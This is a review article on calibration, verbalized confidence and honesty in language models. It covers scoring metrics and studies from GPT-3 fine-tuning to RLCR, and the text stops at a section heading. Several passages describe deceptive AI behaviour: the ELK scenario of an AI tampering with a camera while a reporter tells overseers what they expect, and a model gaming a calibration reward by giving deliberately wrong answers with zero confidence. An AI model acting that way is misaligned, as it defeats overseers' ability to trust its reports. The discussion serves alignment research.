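# Calibration and self-knowledge in language models: from honesty research to mainstream uncertainty estimation

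## What honesty and calibration mean for a language model

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's confidence in its predictions and how often they come true. If a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it rains on about eighty of them. Meteorologists were scoring forecasts in a similar way by 1950, and machine-learning researchers later tested neural networks for calibration. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and the University of Oxford took it up because they wanted language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to be honest. An honest model, in their sense, truthfully communicates what it represents internally, including how unsure it is of an answer. Calibration was a part of honesty that they could already measure.

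Researchers well beyond that group now measure calibration, mostly to catch hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It is less clear how much of the original aim this later work keeps, partly because a model can pass a calibration test without being honest in any interesting sense.

### From scores to answers

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. With logits z and a setting T, the temperature, the probability of token k is

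$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At temperature 1, three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 2.5, they get about 47%, 32% and 21%. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, but the order of the candidates stays the same.

The software running the model writes an answer one token at a time. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling can give different answers to the same question. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole string. The logarithm of this product, the log-probability, is the most direct measure of confidence that an outsider can get from a model.

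Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a log-probability captures uncertainty over tokens, meaning ways of phrasing a claim, while users care about uncertainty over the claim itself. For example, a model that is certain who the first president of the United States was might split its probability evenly between "Washington" and "George Washington", giving each string only 50%. For a short claim, one can add up the probabilities of the paraphrases, but a complex claim has too many to list. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem for multiple-choice questions by labelling each option with a letter, so that every possible answer was a single token. Open-ended questions need another source of confidence, and both groups looked for one in the model's own assessment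 of its answers.

Training affects these probabilities in two stages. Pretraining minimizes negative log-likelihood, which rewards the network for giving high probability to whatever token came next in a huge body of text. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates a result from statistics that, in expectation, this loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. So pretraining pushes towards calibration, at least for next-token predictions on familiar kinds of text. Post-training then turns the raw predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training steers the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly.

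That second objective does not require accurate probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues tested assistants trained with the method from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and found them badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the miscalibration on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

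### Measuring confidence

Guo and colleagues give the standard formal definition. Let Ŷ be the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence attached to the answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of answers, so researchers group answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. Plotting one against the other gives a reliability diagram, where perfect calibration is the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number. For n answers in M bins, where bin m holds the answers in the set B with subscript m,

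$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends somewhat on how predictions are grouped into bins. Guo et al. use bins of equal width, while Lin et al. and Kadavath et al. put the same number of predictions in each bin. With a single bin, ECE would only measure the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Small differences between ECE figures from different papers therefore deserve little weight. For high-stakes uses, Guo et al. also define maximum calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

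The Brier score skips the binning. For N answers with stated probabilities p and outcomes c (1 if right, 0 if wrong),

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gives 50% to everything scores 0.25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest at p = q.

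Discrimination is a separate matter: how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Despite the name it has a simple reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; with s for the confidence score, and ties counting half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\mathrm{right}} > s_{\mathrm{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\mathrm{right}} = s_{\mathrm{wrong}})$$

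A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Three hypothetical models show how the measures differ. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 60 right. Model A gives 60% confidence to every answer. Model B gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 are right. Model C gives the same answers as Model B, but with half the confidence in each.

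| Model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers, 15% on 40 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 |
| C | 45% on 60 answers, 7.5% on 40 | 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.229 |

Models A and B both have an ECE of zero because their confidence matches the share of right answers at every level they use. Model B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 54 × 34 = 1,836 pairs, and the scores tie in 528. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875. Model A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer 50%. Model B's squared errors add up to 10.5 over the 100 answers, for a Brier score of 0.105. Model C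 ranks its answers exactly as Model B does, so it has the same AUROC, but its confidence is far too low, which worsens both its ECE and its Brier score.

For a user, the difference between Models A and B is large. Someone who accepts only Model B's 90% answers gets 54 right and 6 wrong. Model A gives the user no way to pick out a more reliable subset, so they must accept all 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, or none. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a case like Model A to argue that researchers have relied too much on calibration. They review published results on factual question answering and find that existing confidence signals mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, so Model B would be a little better than the current norm. Model C is much easier to fix than Model A, because doubling Model C's numbers is enough, while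 no rescaling would help Model A.

### Honesty as a safety goal

One reason people worried about dangerous AI care about calibration and self-knowledge is that both can be seen as part of honesty, and honesty as part of alignment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic, proposes that an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. It says an honest AI should give accurate information and be calibrated, so that when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The AI should also be honest about its own capabilities and knowledge, and imitating "a seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough. Ideally, it would also be honest about its internal state, so far as it has access to that information.

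Askell and colleagues worried about imitation because of their own method. They had found that a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations was enough to make a raw language model behave like a decent assistant. But a model that continues such a script may sound honest without being honest, for instance when it implies that it can book a flight. They also thought honesty was a tractable place to start because it is more objective than the other two criteria, so some of the training might need no human judgement. They suggest calibration training as a candidate, both on factual claims and on claims about the model's internal state. A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported that its techniques improved honesty but solved only a small part of the problem.

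*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly by Oxford researchers on how society might govern AI speech, separates two ideas that Askell and colleagues, writing two months later, both call "honest". The paper calls a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. It calls a system undeluded if all its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, while an honest but deluded system can state falsehoods that it believes.

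Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a basis for standards and regulation. Truthfulness can be checked against the world, but checking honesty requires finding out what a system believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to a model like GPT-3. A developer could also build a system too opaque for anyone to show that it is dishonest. Training that punished dishonesty while rewarding some falsehood could teach the system to believe the falsehood, a failure they label "strategic delusion". A system's statements about itself, such as "I don't know", are especially hard to check. Without reliable tools for looking inside the system, evaluators have only indirect evidence, such as whether its other behaviour fits the claim. Even so, they list being well-calibrated, self-aware and open about the limits of one's knowledge among the marks of a broadly truthful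 system, and they think honesty is worth understanding and rewarding as one component of a standard.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more worrying scenario. An AI operates a vault to protect a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and picks plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, so the obvious remedy is to ask it about the diamond. This could be done by attaching a question-answering component, a "reporter", and training it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers.

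But two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers are identical on every training question but diverge once the system can fool the people watching, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the people labelling the training data make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. ARC saw the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

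Lin and colleagues built on all three of these sources when they defined honesty for their own experiments. They call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any internal state. This definition is stricter than the one in *Truthful AI*. A system that says nothing about the tampered camera is honest under the *Truthful AI* definition, because it has stated nothing it disbelieves, but it meets Lin and colleagues' definition only if it could report the tampering when asked. They wanted this stronger property so that a model with a misinformed or malign internal state could tell people about it in time for them to act.

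Kadavath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, cast the net wider still. They use honesty as an umbrella term for five overlapping ideas:

- Truthfulness: whether the AI provides factually accurate information, which includes finding and using sources properly.
- Calibration: whether its probabilistic predictions match how often things happen.
- Self-knowledge: whether it knows what it knows, and can predict its own behaviour and reasoning.
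- Explainability: whether it reveals its "thinking" completely and faithfully.
- Non-deceptiveness: whether training can avoid teaching it to lie, for instance where human raters reward pleasant misconceptions.

They say that this is not a precise taxonomy and that their experiments cover only truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. They include truthfulness in honesty, whereas Lin and colleagues still consider a model honest if it sincerely reports a false belief. Definitions have continued to vary. In later tests of ways to make models more honest, Anthropic counted a response as dishonest if it contained a lie, and noted that its definition of a lie differed from the everyday one, which typically involves an intent to deceive. Lin and colleagues' narrower sense of honesty is the relevant one for judging whether a model truthfully reports its own state of knowledge, and factual accuracy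 is a separate property.

### Calibration without honesty

Lin and colleagues recognized that a model could do well on their measure and still miss their goal, because it could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, without having the same "beliefs" as that person. Its stated 70% would then reflect how such a person talks, much as the human simulator's answers reflect what an observer would think.

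They offer a reason to doubt that this happens in practice. The model they used, OpenAI's GPT-3, has very different strengths from a person. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people on arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. Copying human expressions of doubt would therefore leave it poorly calibrated about its own answers. If it is well calibrated on diverse questions after training, they think it is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

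That argument works fairly well against one kind of imitation, but less well against a model that has learned in training which types of question it tends to get wrong. Such a model could report 20% confidence on every long multiplication and match its average accuracy, with no information about whether any particular answer is correct. Model A is the extreme case, perfectly calibrated because it always reports its overall success rate. A model can also be honest in Lin and colleagues' sense but badly calibrated, if its internal confidence is too high and it faithfully reports 95% on answers that are right 70% of the time.

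Kadavath and colleagues give calibration more weight as a stepping stone. They argue that if a model is calibrated when someone asks whether it can answer a particular question, it must have some knowledge of itself. This seems right if its replies also distinguish the questions the model can answer from those it can't, and if the model isn't just judging how hard a question is for anyone. They acknowledge this second condition in a footnote and partially tested it. They also note that their work does not address models that learn to deceive human raters to please them, which would undercut any simple trend in honest self-evaluation.

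### Calibration research before 2022

Researchers outside the safety community had been testing neural networks for calibration for years, for the more immediate reason that a self-driving car or a diagnostic system should hand over to another sensor or a doctor when it is likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer image classifier of 1990s design with a 110-layer network from 2016. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Making networks deeper or wider generally raised expected calibration error (ECE), as did two changes in training practice that had become common, batch normalization (which steadies the signals passing between layers) and a weaker penalty on large weights.

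Guo and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, though they did not claim to have proved a cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident, and large networks have the capacity to keep doing so. In one training run, error on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

Their remedy was temperature scaling. After training, one finds the single value of T that maximizes likelihood on held-out examples and divides all logits by it from then on. This worked surprisingly well on most datasets. It cannot change any answer, because the top-scoring option stays on top, so *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats it as a baseline that preserves accuracy. For a choice between two options, it cannot change the ranking of the confidences either, so discrimination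 stays the same. Temperature scaling also bears out the caveat of Lin and colleagues, because the person fitting T supplies the missing information about the network's track record, and the network becomes calibrated without having reported anything.

Desai and Durrett (2020) studied calibration in language models in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which were widely used at the time and fine-tuned for particular tasks, and found them well calibrated on data like their training data but less so on harder data. On SWAG, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four, RoBERTa was 82% accurate with an ECE of 1.76 percentage points. On HellaSWAG, an adversarial variant, its accuracy dropped to 42% and its ECE rose to 11.93. A temperature fitted on SWAG reduced the ECE only to 11.22.

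Label smoothing did help. It trains the model towards targets such as 90%, 5% and 5% instead of 100%, 0% and 0%. It cut the calibration error on HellaSWAG to 2.14 but raised the error on SWAG itself from 1.76 to 8.81. Smoothing makes a model less confident overall, which improves calibration where the model is often wrong and worsens it where the model is usually right. Desai and Durrett describe a calibrated model as giving a signal that it "knows what it doesn't know". They put that phrase in quotation marks, and it seems right not to take it literally.

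Researchers next studied models that write out their answers. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of three such models (T5, BART and GPT-2) were calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Calibration improved when they trained the models further, adjusted the probabilities afterwards, or changed the inputs and outputs. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that good calibration in earlier work had typically required some such adjustment. Part of what was new in their paper was the finding that large pretrained models could be well calibrated without it if the questions came in the right format.

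All but one of these studies read confidence off the probabilities. The exception, and the closest forerunner of the 2022 papers, is *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), by Mielke, Szlam and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research. They found that the doubt or confidence in the wording of replies from chatbots built for casual conversation did not match the chance that the replies were correct. But they could predict accurately which replies were likely to be right, and when they built those predictions into the training of a model whose style of generation they could control, its wording tracked its correctness much better. They called their subject transparency about ignorance, which is close to what Askell and colleagues asked for a year later. Kadavath and colleagues described the paper as perhaps the most similar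 work to their own.

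## Stating confidence in words

Lin and colleagues had the model write its confidence next to its answer, as a person might say "I'm about 60% sure". They call this verbalized probability, and most later papers call it verbalized confidence. A user can ask for it from any system that produces text, including one that looks up facts in outside sources and has no usable log-probabilities. But pretraining does little to train a model to produce accurate numbers about itself, since the text it learns from records how sure people were of their own claims. So Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to do this on arithmetic.

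### Teaching GPT-3 to rate its own arithmetic

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" introduced CalibratedMath, a test suite of 21 kinds of arithmetic question that a program can generate. Seven kinds involve addition and subtraction, including rounding and continuing a sequence. Eight involve multiplication and division, including remainders and percentages. The other six have many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". Most kinds come in several levels of difficulty, depending on the number of digits and how the numbers are formatted. GPT-3 was much better at some levels than at others. This variation matters because a model with the same accuracy at every level could be calibrated by always stating the same confidence. Smaller models were unsuitable because they did so badly that stating 0% confidence on every question would have looked reasonably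 calibrated.

To make the training data, Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each addition and subtraction sub-task, a sub-task being one kind of question at one level of difficulty. This gave about 10,000 answers. They labeled each answer with a confidence equal to the share of answers GPT-3 had got right in that sub-task. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data to produce the label when given a question and its own answer. They stopped after about 2,700 examples because further training improved the fit to the labels without improving predictions about individual answers.

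The confidence labels were crude. In one example GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label was 19% because the model got most questions of that type wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the method worked well enough. They also tried replacing the numbers with five words, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. Meaningless names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the words in this experiment were codes for probabilities.

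The tests used the multi-answer questions and the multiplication and division questions, neither of which had appeared in training. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the addition and subtraction tasks and 65% on the multi-answer ones, so a model that applied its usual confidence from training to the multi-answer questions would be far too unsure. Multiplication and division were somewhat harder than the training questions. The answers stayed fixed throughout, so training could change only the confidence attached to them.

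Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence with two measures based on the probabilities it assigns to words, and with a constant baseline. The answer logit is the normalized log-probability of the answer GPT-3 gave, with no extra training. The indirect logit is the log-probability of the word "True" when it follows the answer, after fine-tuning on whether each answer was correct. It closely resembles P(True), the measure Kadavath and colleagues used. The constant baseline gave every answer the same confidence, the value that scored best on the training questions.

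The results below used numbers as labels. The mean squared error is the Brier score multiplied by 100. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy across bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
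|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The stated numbers were clearly best on multi-answer questions but, by both measures, the worst of the four on multiplication and division. Their squared error there was only slightly higher than if the model had given the same confidence every time, but their calibration error was more than double (19.0 against 8.5). Lin and colleagues say the stated numbers generalize reasonably well to both test sets, which seems generous for multiplication and division. The version with words did better there, with a squared error of 12.7, but its squared error on multi-answer questions was 29.0. Even the small change from numbers to five codes therefore moved the multi-answer result by 7 points, about as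 much as the gap between the coded version and the answer logit.

The answer logit was also at a disadvantage on multi-answer questions, because the model has to split its probability between all the right answers, as it does between "Washington" and "George Washington". The indirect logit doesn't have this problem. Lin and colleagues attributed its poor score to overfitting, since they had no good way of deciding when to stop its training.

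When GPT-3 was instead fine-tuned on multiplication and division, its stated numbers scored 36.3 on multi-answer questions, barely better than the answer logit's 37.4 (lower is better). GPT-3 was right so rarely on the new training questions that few labels were above 50%, and the fine-tuned model seemed to produce only numbers it had seen in training.

### What GPT-3 had learned

Lin and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the model had not simply learned to read out its own log-probabilities. The stated numbers did better than the answer logit on multi-answer questions, and the two did well and badly on different sub-tasks, with only a moderate correlation between them on multiplication and division. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer logit is at a disadvantage on multi-answer questions and a model could start from its log-probabilities and correct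 them for the type of question. The moderate correlation is better evidence, and it rules out straightforward copying.

The model might also have picked up simple cues, such as larger numbers being harder. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, to predict the labels from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared error was 29.7 on multi-answer questions and 17.7 on multiplication and division, where lower is better. They compared it with the version of GPT-3 that used words, which scored 29.0 and 12.7, nearly the same on the first set and clearly better on the second. The version that used numbers scored 22.0 and 15.5, so its advantage over the regression was larger on multi-answer questions and smaller on multiplication and division. Both versions did better than the regression on both sets, which is fairly good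 evidence that GPT-3 was using more than these three cues, though it doesn't rule out subtler ones.

The positive evidence is weaker. Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model summarizes a text, for each question and answer. The classifier could partly separate right answers from wrong ones, but its squared errors of 31.2 and 14.0 were only a little better than the constant baseline's. The embeddings came from a related GPT-3 model fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning. Lin and colleagues also found that with 50 labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was nearly as well calibrated without fine-tuning as with it. Fifty examples cover very little of the space of questions, so GPT-3 probably already had some internal representation related to its own accuracy, and the examples helped it identify the task.

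From this they tentatively conclude that GPT-3 learns to express uncertainty it already had, and so shows "honesty" in their sense. That is hard to establish because every answer in a sub-task had the same label, so training did not directly reward the model for telling a right answer from a wrong one of the same type.

### Asking chatbots directly

The 2022 experiment needed fine-tuning. By 2023 the most widely used models were chatbots post-trained to follow instructions, and researchers could ask them how confident they were. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this in *Just Ask for Calibration* with ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2, using trivia, school science and questions designed around common misconceptions. Token probabilities were not available for several of these models, so for comparison the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of the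 most common answer as a measure of confidence.

Tian and colleagues compared three ways of getting a confidence score from ChatGPT. On science questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.256 when the score was the share of sampled answers that agreed, 0.234 when the model gave one guess with a probability, and 0.065 when it gave four guesses with a probability for each and they used the most likely one. On trivia the three figures were 0.140, 0.068 and 0.054. GPT-4's ECE on the science questions also fell, from 0.219 to 0.056 with four guesses. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not help.

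These are large improvements in calibration, but the models improved less at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a temperature fitted to each method, ChatGPT's Brier score on trivia was 0.142 for the share of sampled answers and 0.144 for four stated guesses, so rescaling could also have produced most of the gain there. On the questions about misconceptions, its score improved from 0.345 to 0.284. Claude 1 and Llama 2 got worse on trivia, with Claude 1's score rising from 0.117 to 0.160 when it stated a single probability. Tian and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how far the results extend beyond short factual questions.

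They also had ChatGPT choose from a list of verbal phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". When they converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people, its ECE on science questions was 0.166. When they instead used how often the model had been right after choosing each phrase on other questions, the ECE was 0.064. The lower figure shows that the phrases carried information. It doesn't show that the model knew what they meant, because people supplied its track record, as with temperature scaling.

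*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), from about the same time, was much less encouraging. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on a wider range of questions that included arithmetic, law and business ethics. When simply asked for their confidence, the models mostly answered between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and were right much less often than that. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. If so, this is the imitation Lin and colleagues worried about, except that the people being imitated were not calibrated either.

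Several prompts inspired by human conversation reduced the overconfidence. One asks about the answer in a fresh chat, on the theory that people find it easier to spot errors in someone else's work. Another has the model rate its confidence in each step of its reasoning and multiplies the ratings, so ten steps at 95% give about 60% overall. The best prompts greatly reduced the ECE, but separating right answers from wrong ones remained difficult, especially for questions that needed professional knowledge. Xiong and colleagues describe the gap between their methods and those with access to the model's internals as narrow, citing AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.605. Chance is 0.5, so neither score would be much use for deciding which answers to check.

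The results of Tian and colleagues and of Xiong and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies tested different things. Tian and colleagues mostly measured calibration on factual questions and compared stated confidence with raw probabilities, which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tends to distort. Xiong and colleagues used harder tasks and looked more closely at discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that stated confidence beats raw conditional probabilities, but reports that it is still too high and that methods built on token probabilities generally give better-calibrated estimates.

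### Eighty models and their hedges

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to law. Each model answered with brief reasoning, hedging language and a numerical rating of its uncertainty. This gave three measures of uncertainty: the stated number, the average token probability over the whole response, and the hedging in the response ("probably", "might") as scored by a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick.

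The hedges performed best, beating the runner-up by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC when averaged over all the models. This is surprising because Tian and colleagues found that numbers worked as well as words or better, but their models picked a phrase from a fixed list, whereas here a judge read free text. The token-probability measure was also a weak competitor because it averaged over the whole response, which mostly reflects how predictable the wording of the explanation was. Kadavath and colleagues had instead used the probability of a single letter standing for the answer.

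There are two further reasons for caution. Tao and colleagues checked the judge model only in a small experiment. Also, the smallest models' hedges had surprisingly good AUROCs because these models often ignored the instructions. The judge scored such responses as highly uncertain, and they were usually wrong, so the score reflected failures to follow the format. This comparison doesn't address the separate question of whether a model's hedges agree with its own uncertainty, as measured by asking it again.

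Other results suggest that post-training doesn't always harm calibration. Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the pretrained versions on all three measures of confidence. Versions that reason at length before answering did better still, and across the models Tao and colleagues examined in detail, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. Larger models usually did better, up to a point, and the smallest models' stated numbers and token probabilities were often close to random. Accuracy did not reliably predict good uncertainty estimates. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while a Qwen3 model about 15 points less accurate gave some of the best estimates. The models' hedges separated right from wrong answers better in mathematics and physics than in law and history.

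When measured through hedges, calibration and discrimination were nearly uncorrelated across the models. A developer who picked the model with the lowest ECE would therefore learn almost nothing about which model's hedges best separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Rewarding the true probability

Lin and colleagues said that reinforcement learning with a reward from a proper scoring rule would be a more principled way to train stated confidence than their fixed labels, which they used because OpenAI's interface made that easier. Training with a scoring rule requires knowing only whether each answer was right, not what the model's confidence should be. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty under the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, is lowest when the model states 70% confidence. If the penalty were instead the distance between the stated confidence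 and the outcome, the average would be lowest when the model states 100%.

| Stated confidence | Average squared penalty (Brier) | Average distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time. If the penalty is the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average penalty is lowest when the model states 70%, where it is 0.21. At 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If the penalty is the gap itself, without squaring, the average keeps falling as stated confidence rises, so a model trained on it would learn to claim certainty about any answer more likely right than wrong.

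A problem appears once the model can change its answers as well as its confidence, which Lin and colleagues had prevented by holding the answers fixed. A model that gives an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence pays no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, say that two earlier methods, SaySelf (2024) and Rewarding Doubt (2025), reward only calibration and are open to this trick. Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for being right. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

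$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.25 for one with a 50% chance and 0 for a deliberately wrong one, so the model should always give its best answer and report its true chance of being right.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence and earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that deliberately answering wrong is not the better strategy when the scoring rule is suitably bounded and the bonus for being right is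 large enough.

The researchers tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In some training examples they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs, to give the model a reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives one point for a right answer and none otherwise, and with a separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. They then tested all three on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

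| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

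After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Its ECE on the other datasets was still 0.21, which Damani and colleagues accept is high. The average probability of the answer's tokens in the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.72 on the familiar questions, slightly higher than RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.36. So RLCR mainly put into words, with better-calibrated numbers, a distinction that the token probabilities already made.

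Part of the gain comes from having the model write a paragraph about its uncertainty before giving the number. When Damani and colleagues removed that paragraph, the ECE on familiar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the ordinary model to write one reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward. By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) described RLCR as a drop-in replacement for the ordinary reward.

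It is less clear whether the result counts as honesty in Lin and colleagues' sense. The reward depends only on the stated number and whether the answer was right, so a well-informed imitation would earn the same reward as a sincere report. The model outperformed the separate predictor on new datasets, which is some evidence that it uses its own state, and Damani and colleagues suggest that sharing representations between answering and rating may explain the advantage. They also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence given to each distinct answer. Only one can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on familiar questions but exceeded it on new ones, so the model was still overconfident in answers that contradict each other.

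According to Damani and colleagues, LACIE, a method from 2024, rewards a speaking model during training based on how confident a listening model judges it to be. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that LACIE covers both explicit signs of confidence, like "I'm not sure", and implicit ones, such as background detail or a mention of expertise. A stated number leaves out the implicit signs, since a response can state 60% and still sound certain.

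### A negative result on a small model

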